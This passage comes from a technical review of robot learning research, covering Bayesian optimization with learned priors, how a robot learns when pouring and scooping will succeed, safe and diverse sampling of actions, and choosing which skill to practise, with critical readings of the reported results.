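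The assumption about basis functions is further from practice. The theorem takes them as given, but Wang, Kim and Kaelbling trained them in their experiment using a neural network with one hidden layer, and they say they have no guarantee for that. They used basis functions only on a smooth synthetic problem. Both robot problems used finite lists, so the experiments don't show whether learned basis functions can represent the abrupt change between a placement that fits and one in collision.

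### Experiments

Wang, Kim and Kaelbling compared the method with random choice and two baselines, Plain and TLSM-BO. Plain is ordinary Bayesian optimization with a squared exponential kernel, in which the covariance between two points falls smoothly with distance. It fits the kernel's parameters to the scores it has collected. TLSM-BO also uses scores from earlier functions, but it needs more computation as the amount of past data grows, so they limited it to 1,000 data points.

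The synthetic functions had two inputs and came from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, so Plain had the right kind of kernel. The earlier data consisted of 100 functions with 1,000 points each. With only 10% of these data, the new method did as well as Plain after ten trials, so estimating the prior did little harm even compared with using a well-chosen kernel. The results run to 100 trials, but the theorem covers at most 81 when N = 100 and δ = 0.1.

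The second problem was BOX's grasp selection task, with 162 grasps and 1,800 earlier scenes. With 1% of the data, the method did as badly as TLSM-BO. If the percentage refers to scenes, 1% is 18, fewer than the 24 that the theorem requires for five trials at δ = 0.1. With more data, the method beat both baselines after five trials. The third problem was BOX's pick-and-place task, with 1,000 options and 1,500 earlier scenes. The method again did poorly with 1% of the data but clearly beat the baselines with more. Plain and TLSM-BO did worse than random choice.

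Wang, Kim and Kaelbling attribute the baselines' poor results to their kernels, with good reason. A grasp's description includes angles, and a squared exponential kernel treats 1° and 359° as far apart although they are almost the same direction. DOO, which also relies on distance, had done badly in BOX's grasp experiment.

But the baselines had other handicaps. They used the exploration weight derived for the new method's estimation errors, which may have made them explore too much with only five trials. TLSM-BO used only 1,000 scores, less than 1% of the full grasp data set, and Plain had to fit its kernel to just a few scores.

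Wang, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-trained Gaussian processes for Bayesian optimization*, show how poorly a Gaussian process fitted to a few observations can model the whole function. They fitted one Gaussian process to three observations of a synthetic function and trained another on three related functions. The first had the lower loss on the three observations (2.4 against 3.1), but on 200 points across the whole function its loss was 1,133, against −245 for the second.

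The robot results are therefore good evidence that a covariance learned from past scenes beats an off-the-shelf kernel, but weaker evidence that it beats distance-based kernels in general. Testing the general claim would require a distance-based kernel that handles angles properly, is fitted to all the earlier data, and has its own exploration weight.

### HyperBO

Wang, by then at Google, worked with Dahl and others to develop the idea into HyperBO, a method for tuning the settings used to train neural networks, such as the learning rate. HyperBO adjusts a mean function and kernel, both built on a neural network, to make the earlier scores as probable as possible, so the earlier functions no longer need to be measured at the same points. When they are, it can match the sample mean and covariance directly. *Pre-training helps Bayesian optimization too* (2022), a shorter paper on HyperBO,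 again keeps the prior fixed during the search to avoid the chicken-and-egg dilemma.

To test HyperBO, Wang, Dahl and colleagues used about 12,000 machine-days to train networks with some 50,000 combinations of settings. On most test tasks, HyperBO needed at most a third as many trials as the best competing method to reach the same result. But with four measurements per earlier task, it did worse than ordinary Bayesian optimization with a carefully hand-tuned prior, and HyperBO needed 18 or more earlier tasks to do better.

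Some of their results bear on the assumptions behind the robot work. On a second benchmark, a few of the earlier functions were completely flat, but none of the test functions were. In those cases, a better fit to the earlier functions tended to go with higher regret, as one would expect if the functions didn't all come from one distribution. HyperBO still performed competitively there.

They also faced a version of the infeasible-grasp problem, because some settings make training fail and return no score. They assigned these settings the lowest value on their scale, and HyperBO beat the hand-tuned prior on eight of nine tasks. But they consider this scoring rule a stopgap, and point out that a robot has the same difficulty when a planner or controller fails.

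The new proofs simplify those of 2018 and, in their words, "fixed issues with coefficients". The bound on regret becomes:

R<sub>T</sub> < O(√(T/(N − T − 1)) + √log(1/δ)) × O(√(ρ<sub>T</sub>/T) + σ)

More trials reduce the second factor but increase the first. Each trial adds a coefficient that the method must estimate from the same N functions, so the predictions can move further from those of the true prior as trials accumulate. The formula still does not include the number of options. The theorem applies only to finite lists of options, and it requires every option to have been measured on every earlier function and at least as many functions as options. Wang, Dahl and colleagues leave the general case open, and they consider the 2018 theorem for continuous choices impractical because it requires linear kernels and exact solutions to linear systems.

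In practice, a few earlier functions can be enough to estimate the prior if each has many measurements and the kernel depends only on the distance between points, because each part of a function then serves almost as a separate example. Wang, Kim and Kaelbling had rejected that assumption about the kernel for robots, so a planner choosing among grasps probably can't use this approach to need fewer earlier scenes.

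### Later theory

Much of the theory still assumes a known prior. Iwazaki (2025) proved sharper bounds on cumulative regret under that assumption in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*. Cumulative regret is the sum over all trials of the gap between the best possible score and the score obtained. For some sufficiently smooth kernels, the bound grows roughly like √T over T trials, so the average gap per trial shrinks towards zero.

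Other researchers identify the prior during the search. *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling* (Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) assumes that the true prior is one of a finite set of candidates. Its algorithm, HP-GP-TS, gives each candidate a probability. At every step it draws a candidate according to these probabilities, draws a score function from that candidate's updated Gaussian process, and tries the option that scores highest on that function. It then raises the probability of the candidates that predicted the result well. The randomness keeps it from committing too early to a wrong prior.

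They prove that the algorithm's expected cumulative regret grows more slowly than T if the starting probabilities correctly describe how the true prior was chosen. In their experiments, regret did not increase with the number of candidates. They also found that the published 2023 proof for the same algorithm was invalid, as was a related 2022 proof. For a second algorithm, which discards candidates that predict badly, their bound contains a term they could not control.

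This approach needs no earlier functions, but someone has to specify a set of candidate priors that includes the right one. That is realistic when only the function's smoothness is uncertain. It is much harder for 162 grasps whose scores depend on shelves, clutter and the arm's reach, where the covariance alone has 13,203 separate entries.

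## Learning when a new skill works and sampling from what was learned

Before a planner can use a new skill such as pouring, it needs a model of which pours will get the liquid into the bowl. Wang, Garrett and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot learn this model from a few trial pours and give the planner a sampler for pours that should work.

Kaelbling and her colleagues describe a pour by context parameters, which are given, and control parameters, which the robot chooses. In their later 3D simulation, the context parameters are the sizes of the cup and the bowl (six numbers). The control parameters are the cup's starting position, the point it turns around and how far it tips (five numbers). A pour succeeds if its score is above zero. Getting 90% of the contents into the bowl scores 0, 95% scores 0.5 and 45% scores −0.5. For a given cup and bowl, the control parameters that score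 above zero form the super-level set. The robot has to learn this whole set because the best pour may be out of reach.

The learned model covers only the cup's movement relative to the bowl. The planner finds the grasp and the arm's path, so the robot doesn't have to relearn pouring when someone moves the bowl.

The robot also learns more from graded scores than from a record of successes and failures. Two almost identical pours that deliver 89% and 91% get opposite labels but nearly equal scores. In simulation, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on scores predicted success better than models trained on labels. But somebody has to provide a way to measure the score.

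### Choosing which pour to practise

A Gaussian process predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for every untried pour. The robot needs different rules for choosing pours during practice and during planning, because the most useful practice trial is one whose outcome is hard to predict, while a plan needs pours that will work.

For practice, Wang and colleagues use an existing method called the straddle rule, which picks the pour with the highest value of −|μ| + 1.96σ. This favours pours close to the border between success and failure, and pours about which little is known. Here are four made-up pours, with the upper confidence bound for comparison:

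| Pour | μ | σ | Chance of success | Straddle value | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | over 99.9% | −0.41 | 1.19 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 63% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | −0.8 | 0.2 | under 0.1% | −0.41 | −0.41 |

The upper confidence bound would choose A, which is almost sure to succeed and would teach the robot little. The straddle rule chooses B.

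Both papers state that a pour with a negative straddle value has less than a 5% chance of being in the level set. If that means the set of successful pours, it is wrong, since A has a negative value and almost always succeeds. In *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024) rewrite the value as the smaller of two margins: how far the top of the confidence interval lies above the threshold, and how far the bottom lies below it. It is negative when the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold, so the pour is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which only looks for the highest value, but anyone who discarded pours with negative values would throw away the most reliable ones.

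Inatsu and colleagues also point out that nobody had analysed the original rule theoretically. Their version replaces the weight of 1.96 with one drawn at random before each trial, averaging about 1.25. They prove that the expected loss from misclassified points shrinks to zero, assuming the kernel is known. But Wang and colleagues refit the kernel after every trial, the circular practice that Wang, Kim and Kaelbling questioned.

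### Choosing pours that are safe to plan with

For planning, Wang and colleagues start with a strict test. Suppose the planner will draw T pours and all of them should succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. If the allowed risk is shared equally among them, it is enough that each pour satisfies:

μ > σ √(2 log(T/(2δ)))

For ten pours and 95% probability, the square root is √(2 log 100), or about 3.03. Only pour A in the table passes. The formula uses an approximate limit on the Gaussian tail, and an exact calculation with the same equal shares would require only 2.58σ.

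After a few dozen trials, there may still be no pour that passes the test. In that case, Wang and colleagues accept any pour whose chance of success is at least 95% of the best pour's. If the best has an 84% chance (μ = σ), the sampler accepts pours with chances as low as 80%. Ten pours at 80% would all succeed only 11% of the time if their outcomes were independent. This rule sets no minimum chance of success, so if the best pour has a 40% chance, the sampler accepts others at 38%.

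The text of both papers presents this as a fallback, but the published algorithm always uses it. Even when one pour is practically certain, the sampler therefore accepts others with a 95% chance, and ten independent pours at that level all succeed about 60% of the time. (For their 3D comparison of samplers, Wang and colleagues replaced the 95% with 99%, which raises this to about 90%.)

A plan usually contains only one or two pours, so a 95% chance of success for each may be good enough. The bigger problem is that the planner treats every accepted pour as certain to work. It may use a pour with an 80% chance of success because it found an arm path for it first, even if a safer pour was available. Wang and colleagues suggest adding the risk of failure to the cost of each action in future work.

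In *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (2025), a skill's preconditions include only situations where the estimated probability of a good enough result exceeds a fixed threshold. The method also concentrates on conditions that training covered well, because its estimates are probably unreliable elsewhere.

### Finding safe pours quickly

The simplest method, rejection sampling, draws control parameters uniformly and keeps those that pass the test. If each of five parameters had to lie within a particular fifth of its range, only one draw in 3,125 would succeed.

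Wang and colleagues' adaptive sampler starts from the pour most likely to work and draws others near it. It keeps those that pass, then draws around them. If at least half of a batch passes, the next round searches more widely; otherwise, it searches more narrowly. Without correction, this would oversample the area around the starting point, so the sampler weights each pour by the inverse of the probability density with which it was drawn. With enough draws, the result is close to a uniform sample of all the pours that pass. Each round also includes some draws from the whole range, in case another group of good pours lies far away.

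In Wang and colleagues' 2D kitchen simulation, the adaptive sampler took 0.49 seconds on average to sample 50 pours, compared with 3.10 seconds for rejection sampling. For scooping, the adaptive sampler took 0.74 seconds, while rejection sampling failed to find 50 samples within ten seconds in 49 of 50 runs.

The learned model limited how good the samples could be. In simulation, about 4% of the adaptive sampler's pours failed, compared with 21% of its pushes.

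In the 3D kitchen, 50 pours took an average of 73 seconds with the adaptive sampler and 144 seconds with rejection sampling, and both times varied enormously between runs. The paper gives the same mean and spread for the adaptive sampler's scoops as for its pours, which is probably a copying mistake.

### Offering pours that differ

If a faucet blocks one pour, it will probably block a slightly different one too. So Wang and colleagues have the planner try the most reliable pour first, and then the acceptable pour least like those already tried.

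They measure this with a second kernel, which gives the similarity of two pours as a number between 0 and 1. The diversity of a set S of pours is:

D(S) = log det(Ξ/ζ² + I)

Here Ξ is the table of similarities between the pours, I is the identity matrix, and ζ is a constant set to 0.1 (unrelated to the exploration weight). Two identical pours have a diversity of 5.3, and two completely different ones have a diversity of 9.2. Choosing the pour that adds most to D(S) means choosing the one with the highest remaining variance in a Gaussian process conditioned on the earlier pours. After one pour, a candidate with similarity 0.9 to it has a remaining variance of 0.20, and a candidate with similarity 0.1 has 0.99, so the second is chosen next. Adding pours one at a time like this always achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible diversity for that number of pours.

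But the kernel may measure the wrong differences. In the simplest 2D task, the robot has to push an object off a table, and an obstacle blocks one side or the other. The sampler has no information about the obstacle, so the best strategy is to try one side and, if that fails, the other.

Suppose the first push, from the left, hits the obstacle. Push P also starts from the left but 1.2 units further along the edge, and push Q starts from the right, 1 unit away from the first. If both features have a weight of 1, P's similarity to the first push is exp(−1.2²) = 0.24 and Q's is exp(−1²) = 0.37. P is less similar, so the robot tries it second and hits the same obstacle. The algorithm then multiplies the weight of position along the edge by 0.7, because that feature made P look different. This raises P's similarity to 0.49, above Q's, so the robot tries Q second in the next scene.

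After training, this method found a plan within 0.02 seconds in 99.9% of cases, compared with 87.1% for the adaptive sampler without diversity. Using diversity with a fixed kernel instead of a learned one succeeded in only 82.2% of cases, so learning the kernel clearly helped. The practical gain was tiny, though, because all three methods solved every case within 0.2 seconds.

On the two harder 2D tasks, most of the improvement came from diverse sampling rather than from learning the kernel. When the robot had to pour into a cup beside a wall, success within six seconds rose from 82.4% to 93.6% with a fixed kernel and 94.0% with a learned one. When it also had to grasp a cup in a holder near the top, success rose from 40.9% to 46.3% with the fixed kernel and 49.1% with the learned one.

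The 3D results are weaker. In a task called WASH, the robot pours into a bowl next to a faucet, and in UNCLOG it scoops from a bowl-shaped sink under similar constraints. Wang and colleagues report these success rates within 60 seconds:

| Task | No diversity | Fixed kernel | Learned kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| WASH | 42% ± 10 | 48% ± 8 | 53% ± 6 |
| UNCLOG | 23% ± 13 | 21% ± 9 | 23% ± 12 |

They conclude that the learned kernel generally finds better solutions in both tasks. The WASH results suggest a benefit, although the ranges overlap and come from only five repetitions. The UNCLOG results show no benefit.

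### Does choosing the trials help?

In the 2D kitchen, the Gaussian process with the straddle rule learned to push, pour and scoop from fewer trials than neural networks did. But each trial for the networks used the action with the highest predicted chance of success, so the two methods differed in both the model and the way of choosing trials.

The 3D experiments compare Gaussian processes trained on random trials with others trained on chosen ones. The chosen trials gave better results, especially for predicting which pours and scoops would succeed across the whole range. The best approach was to pick the cup and bowl at random and choose only the control parameters. Wang and colleagues suspect that a learner that chooses everything concentrates on the control parameters, which affect the score more, and tries too few different cups and bowls.

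This only approximated active learning. Each trial took at least 30 seconds to plan and simulate, so the learners picked from 10,000 random trials that Wang and colleagues had already run. Ten thousand points over 11 parameters are about as dense as a grid with two or three values per parameter. Even the nearest stored trial could be quite different from the one the rule would ideally have chosen, which may have made active learning look less useful than it is.

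### Trials on a real robot

Wang and colleagues then trained a PR2, a two-armed research robot, directly on real objects. It poured red wooden beads and scooped chickpeas, and scales under the containers provided the scores. The planner arranged each trial and put the cup back afterwards, so a person only had to clean up spills and swap the objects. Training used 10 bowls, 12 cups and three spoons. Testing used five new bowls, six new cups and the same spoons.

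They compared three learners for each skill. One had 50 random trials, another had about 100 random trials, and the third had 50 random trials followed by about 50 chosen by the straddle rule. Each then made its most confident attempt for every pairing of test objects, which gave 30 pours and 15 scoops per learner. The paper reports success as a percentage, and the percentages fit only if they leave out attempts for which the planner found no arm motion. The counts would then be:

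| Training | Pours with a plan | Successful pours | Scoops with a plan | Successful scoops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random | 26 of 30 | 24 | 9 of 15 | 8 |
| About 100 random | 25 of 30 | 23 | 14 of 15 | 11 |
| 50 random, then about 50 chosen | 28 of 30 | 28 | 14 of 15 | 13 |

Every pour that the actively trained robot carried out succeeded, which is impressive after 100 trials and with unfamiliar cups and bowls. The evidence that choosing the trials improved the results is weaker. Active training led to 28 successes and random training to 23, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two learners were equally good. Doubling the random trials from 50 to 100 produced one fewer success. The comparison also used only one set of training trials per method.

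These tests used each learner's single best pour, so they do not measure the diverse sampler. Wang and colleagues also demonstrated the whole system solving two longer problems, but gave no success rates. In one, a block prevented the robot from grasping the cup, so the robot moved the block first. In the other, neither arm could reach both the cup and the bowl, so the robot pushed the bowl to the middle of the table, then poured. Nobody had taught it to push a bowl in order to pour. The robot looked at the table once before planning and did not correct its plan along the way.

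### Choosing which skill to practise

The straddle rule is used to choose which pour to try, but a household robot must also decide whether to practise pouring. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024), co-written with Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, has the robot spend its free time practising whichever skill would most improve its success on the tasks people give it.

For each skill, the robot estimates how often it succeeds and predicts how much one more round of practice would help. It then calculates how that improvement would change the success rate of whole plans. Suppose a plan needs a pick that works 90% of the time and a sweep that works 50% of the time. The plan then succeeds 45% of the time. If practice would raise the sweep to 60%, the plan would reach 54%. Raising the pick to 95% would only bring it to 47.5%, so the robot practises sweeping. It also learns not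 to practise skills that practice can't improve, such as placing a ball on a slanted table, where it always rolls off.

In simulation, a robot that had to put two toys in a bin practised sweeping them in together about 110 times per run and never practised dropping them in one by one. When the goal was a single toy, it practised dropping about 306 times and never swept.

Kumar and colleagues also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After 240 practice actions, which took one to three hours, its success rate rose from 0% to 80% on a task with a ball and a ring, and from 53% to 93% on tidying a playroom. Each figure comes from 15 attempts, and they did not run any competing method on the robot. They chose the parameters for each practice attempt with a simple rule that mixes the current best guess with random exploration, and they note that Wang and colleagues' method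 could replace this rule.

Looking only one round ahead can lead the robot to practise the wrong skill. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three skills, each of which works 10% of the time and improves by 10 percentage points per practice trial. The first skill alone earns a reward of 1, while the second and third together earn 4. One trial of the first raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.2. One trial of the second gives that pair an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.08, so the robot keeps practising the first. Yet with 20 trials, it could master the other two and earn 4.

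Vats and colleagues' algorithm plans the whole practice budget at once. With a budget of 30 trials, a real robot practised starting a toaster, and with 60 it learned to open and close a microwave, which earned twice the reward. In one simulated task with 22 skills, even random practice beat Kumar and colleagues' rule, which had no basis for choosing a skill when no single round of practice was expected to bring any improvement. Vats and colleagues prove that their allocation is optimal, but only if the robot correctly predicts how quickly each skill will improve. If it overestimates this, it may use its trials on skills it has no time to master.

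A robot can also learn while doing its normal work. *Embodied Lifelong Learning for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2023) retrains diffusion samplers on data from each new planning problem. It keeps a general sampler alongside specialized ones for particular types of object, and gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable in the current situation.

### Learning conditions that nobody specified

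Wang and colleagues assume that engineers have listed the parameters that affect a pour. If the robot poured honey instead of beads, its model would have no parameter to represent the change. *SkillWrapper* (2025) addresses part of this problem by having the robot choose which skills to execute and use the results to invent the symbolic conditions its planner needs. On two real robot platforms, models learned in small settings also worked on larger problems.

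In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) have an AI coding agent write code for physics that a standard simulator lacks, such as glue that hardens or wind from a fan. The agent then estimates the unknown quantities and chooses experiments that should reduce its uncertainty. Unlike Wang and colleagues' planner, it estimates each whole plan's chance of success before choosing one. It solved all 25 simulated runs, while three other approaches using the same language model each solved 14 to 16.

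When Liang and colleagues removed the explicit treatment of uncertainty, the agent still solved 21 runs. Two of the four runs it lost were in a task with balloons that could burst against the ceiling, a mistake the agent could not undo. By the same reasoning, knowing the risk of a bad pour should matter more when the robot has only one cup of liquid than when it can refill it and try again.

The method is slower than the straddle rule, with a median run of 107 minutes, and the agent received the shapes of all the objects in advance. The only evidence from a real robot is one case, in which the agent watched a fan blow at two dominoes and then planned to knock one into a target area with the other. The agent predicted a slide of 10.1 cm, give or take 2.3 cm, and the domino slid 9.9 cm.
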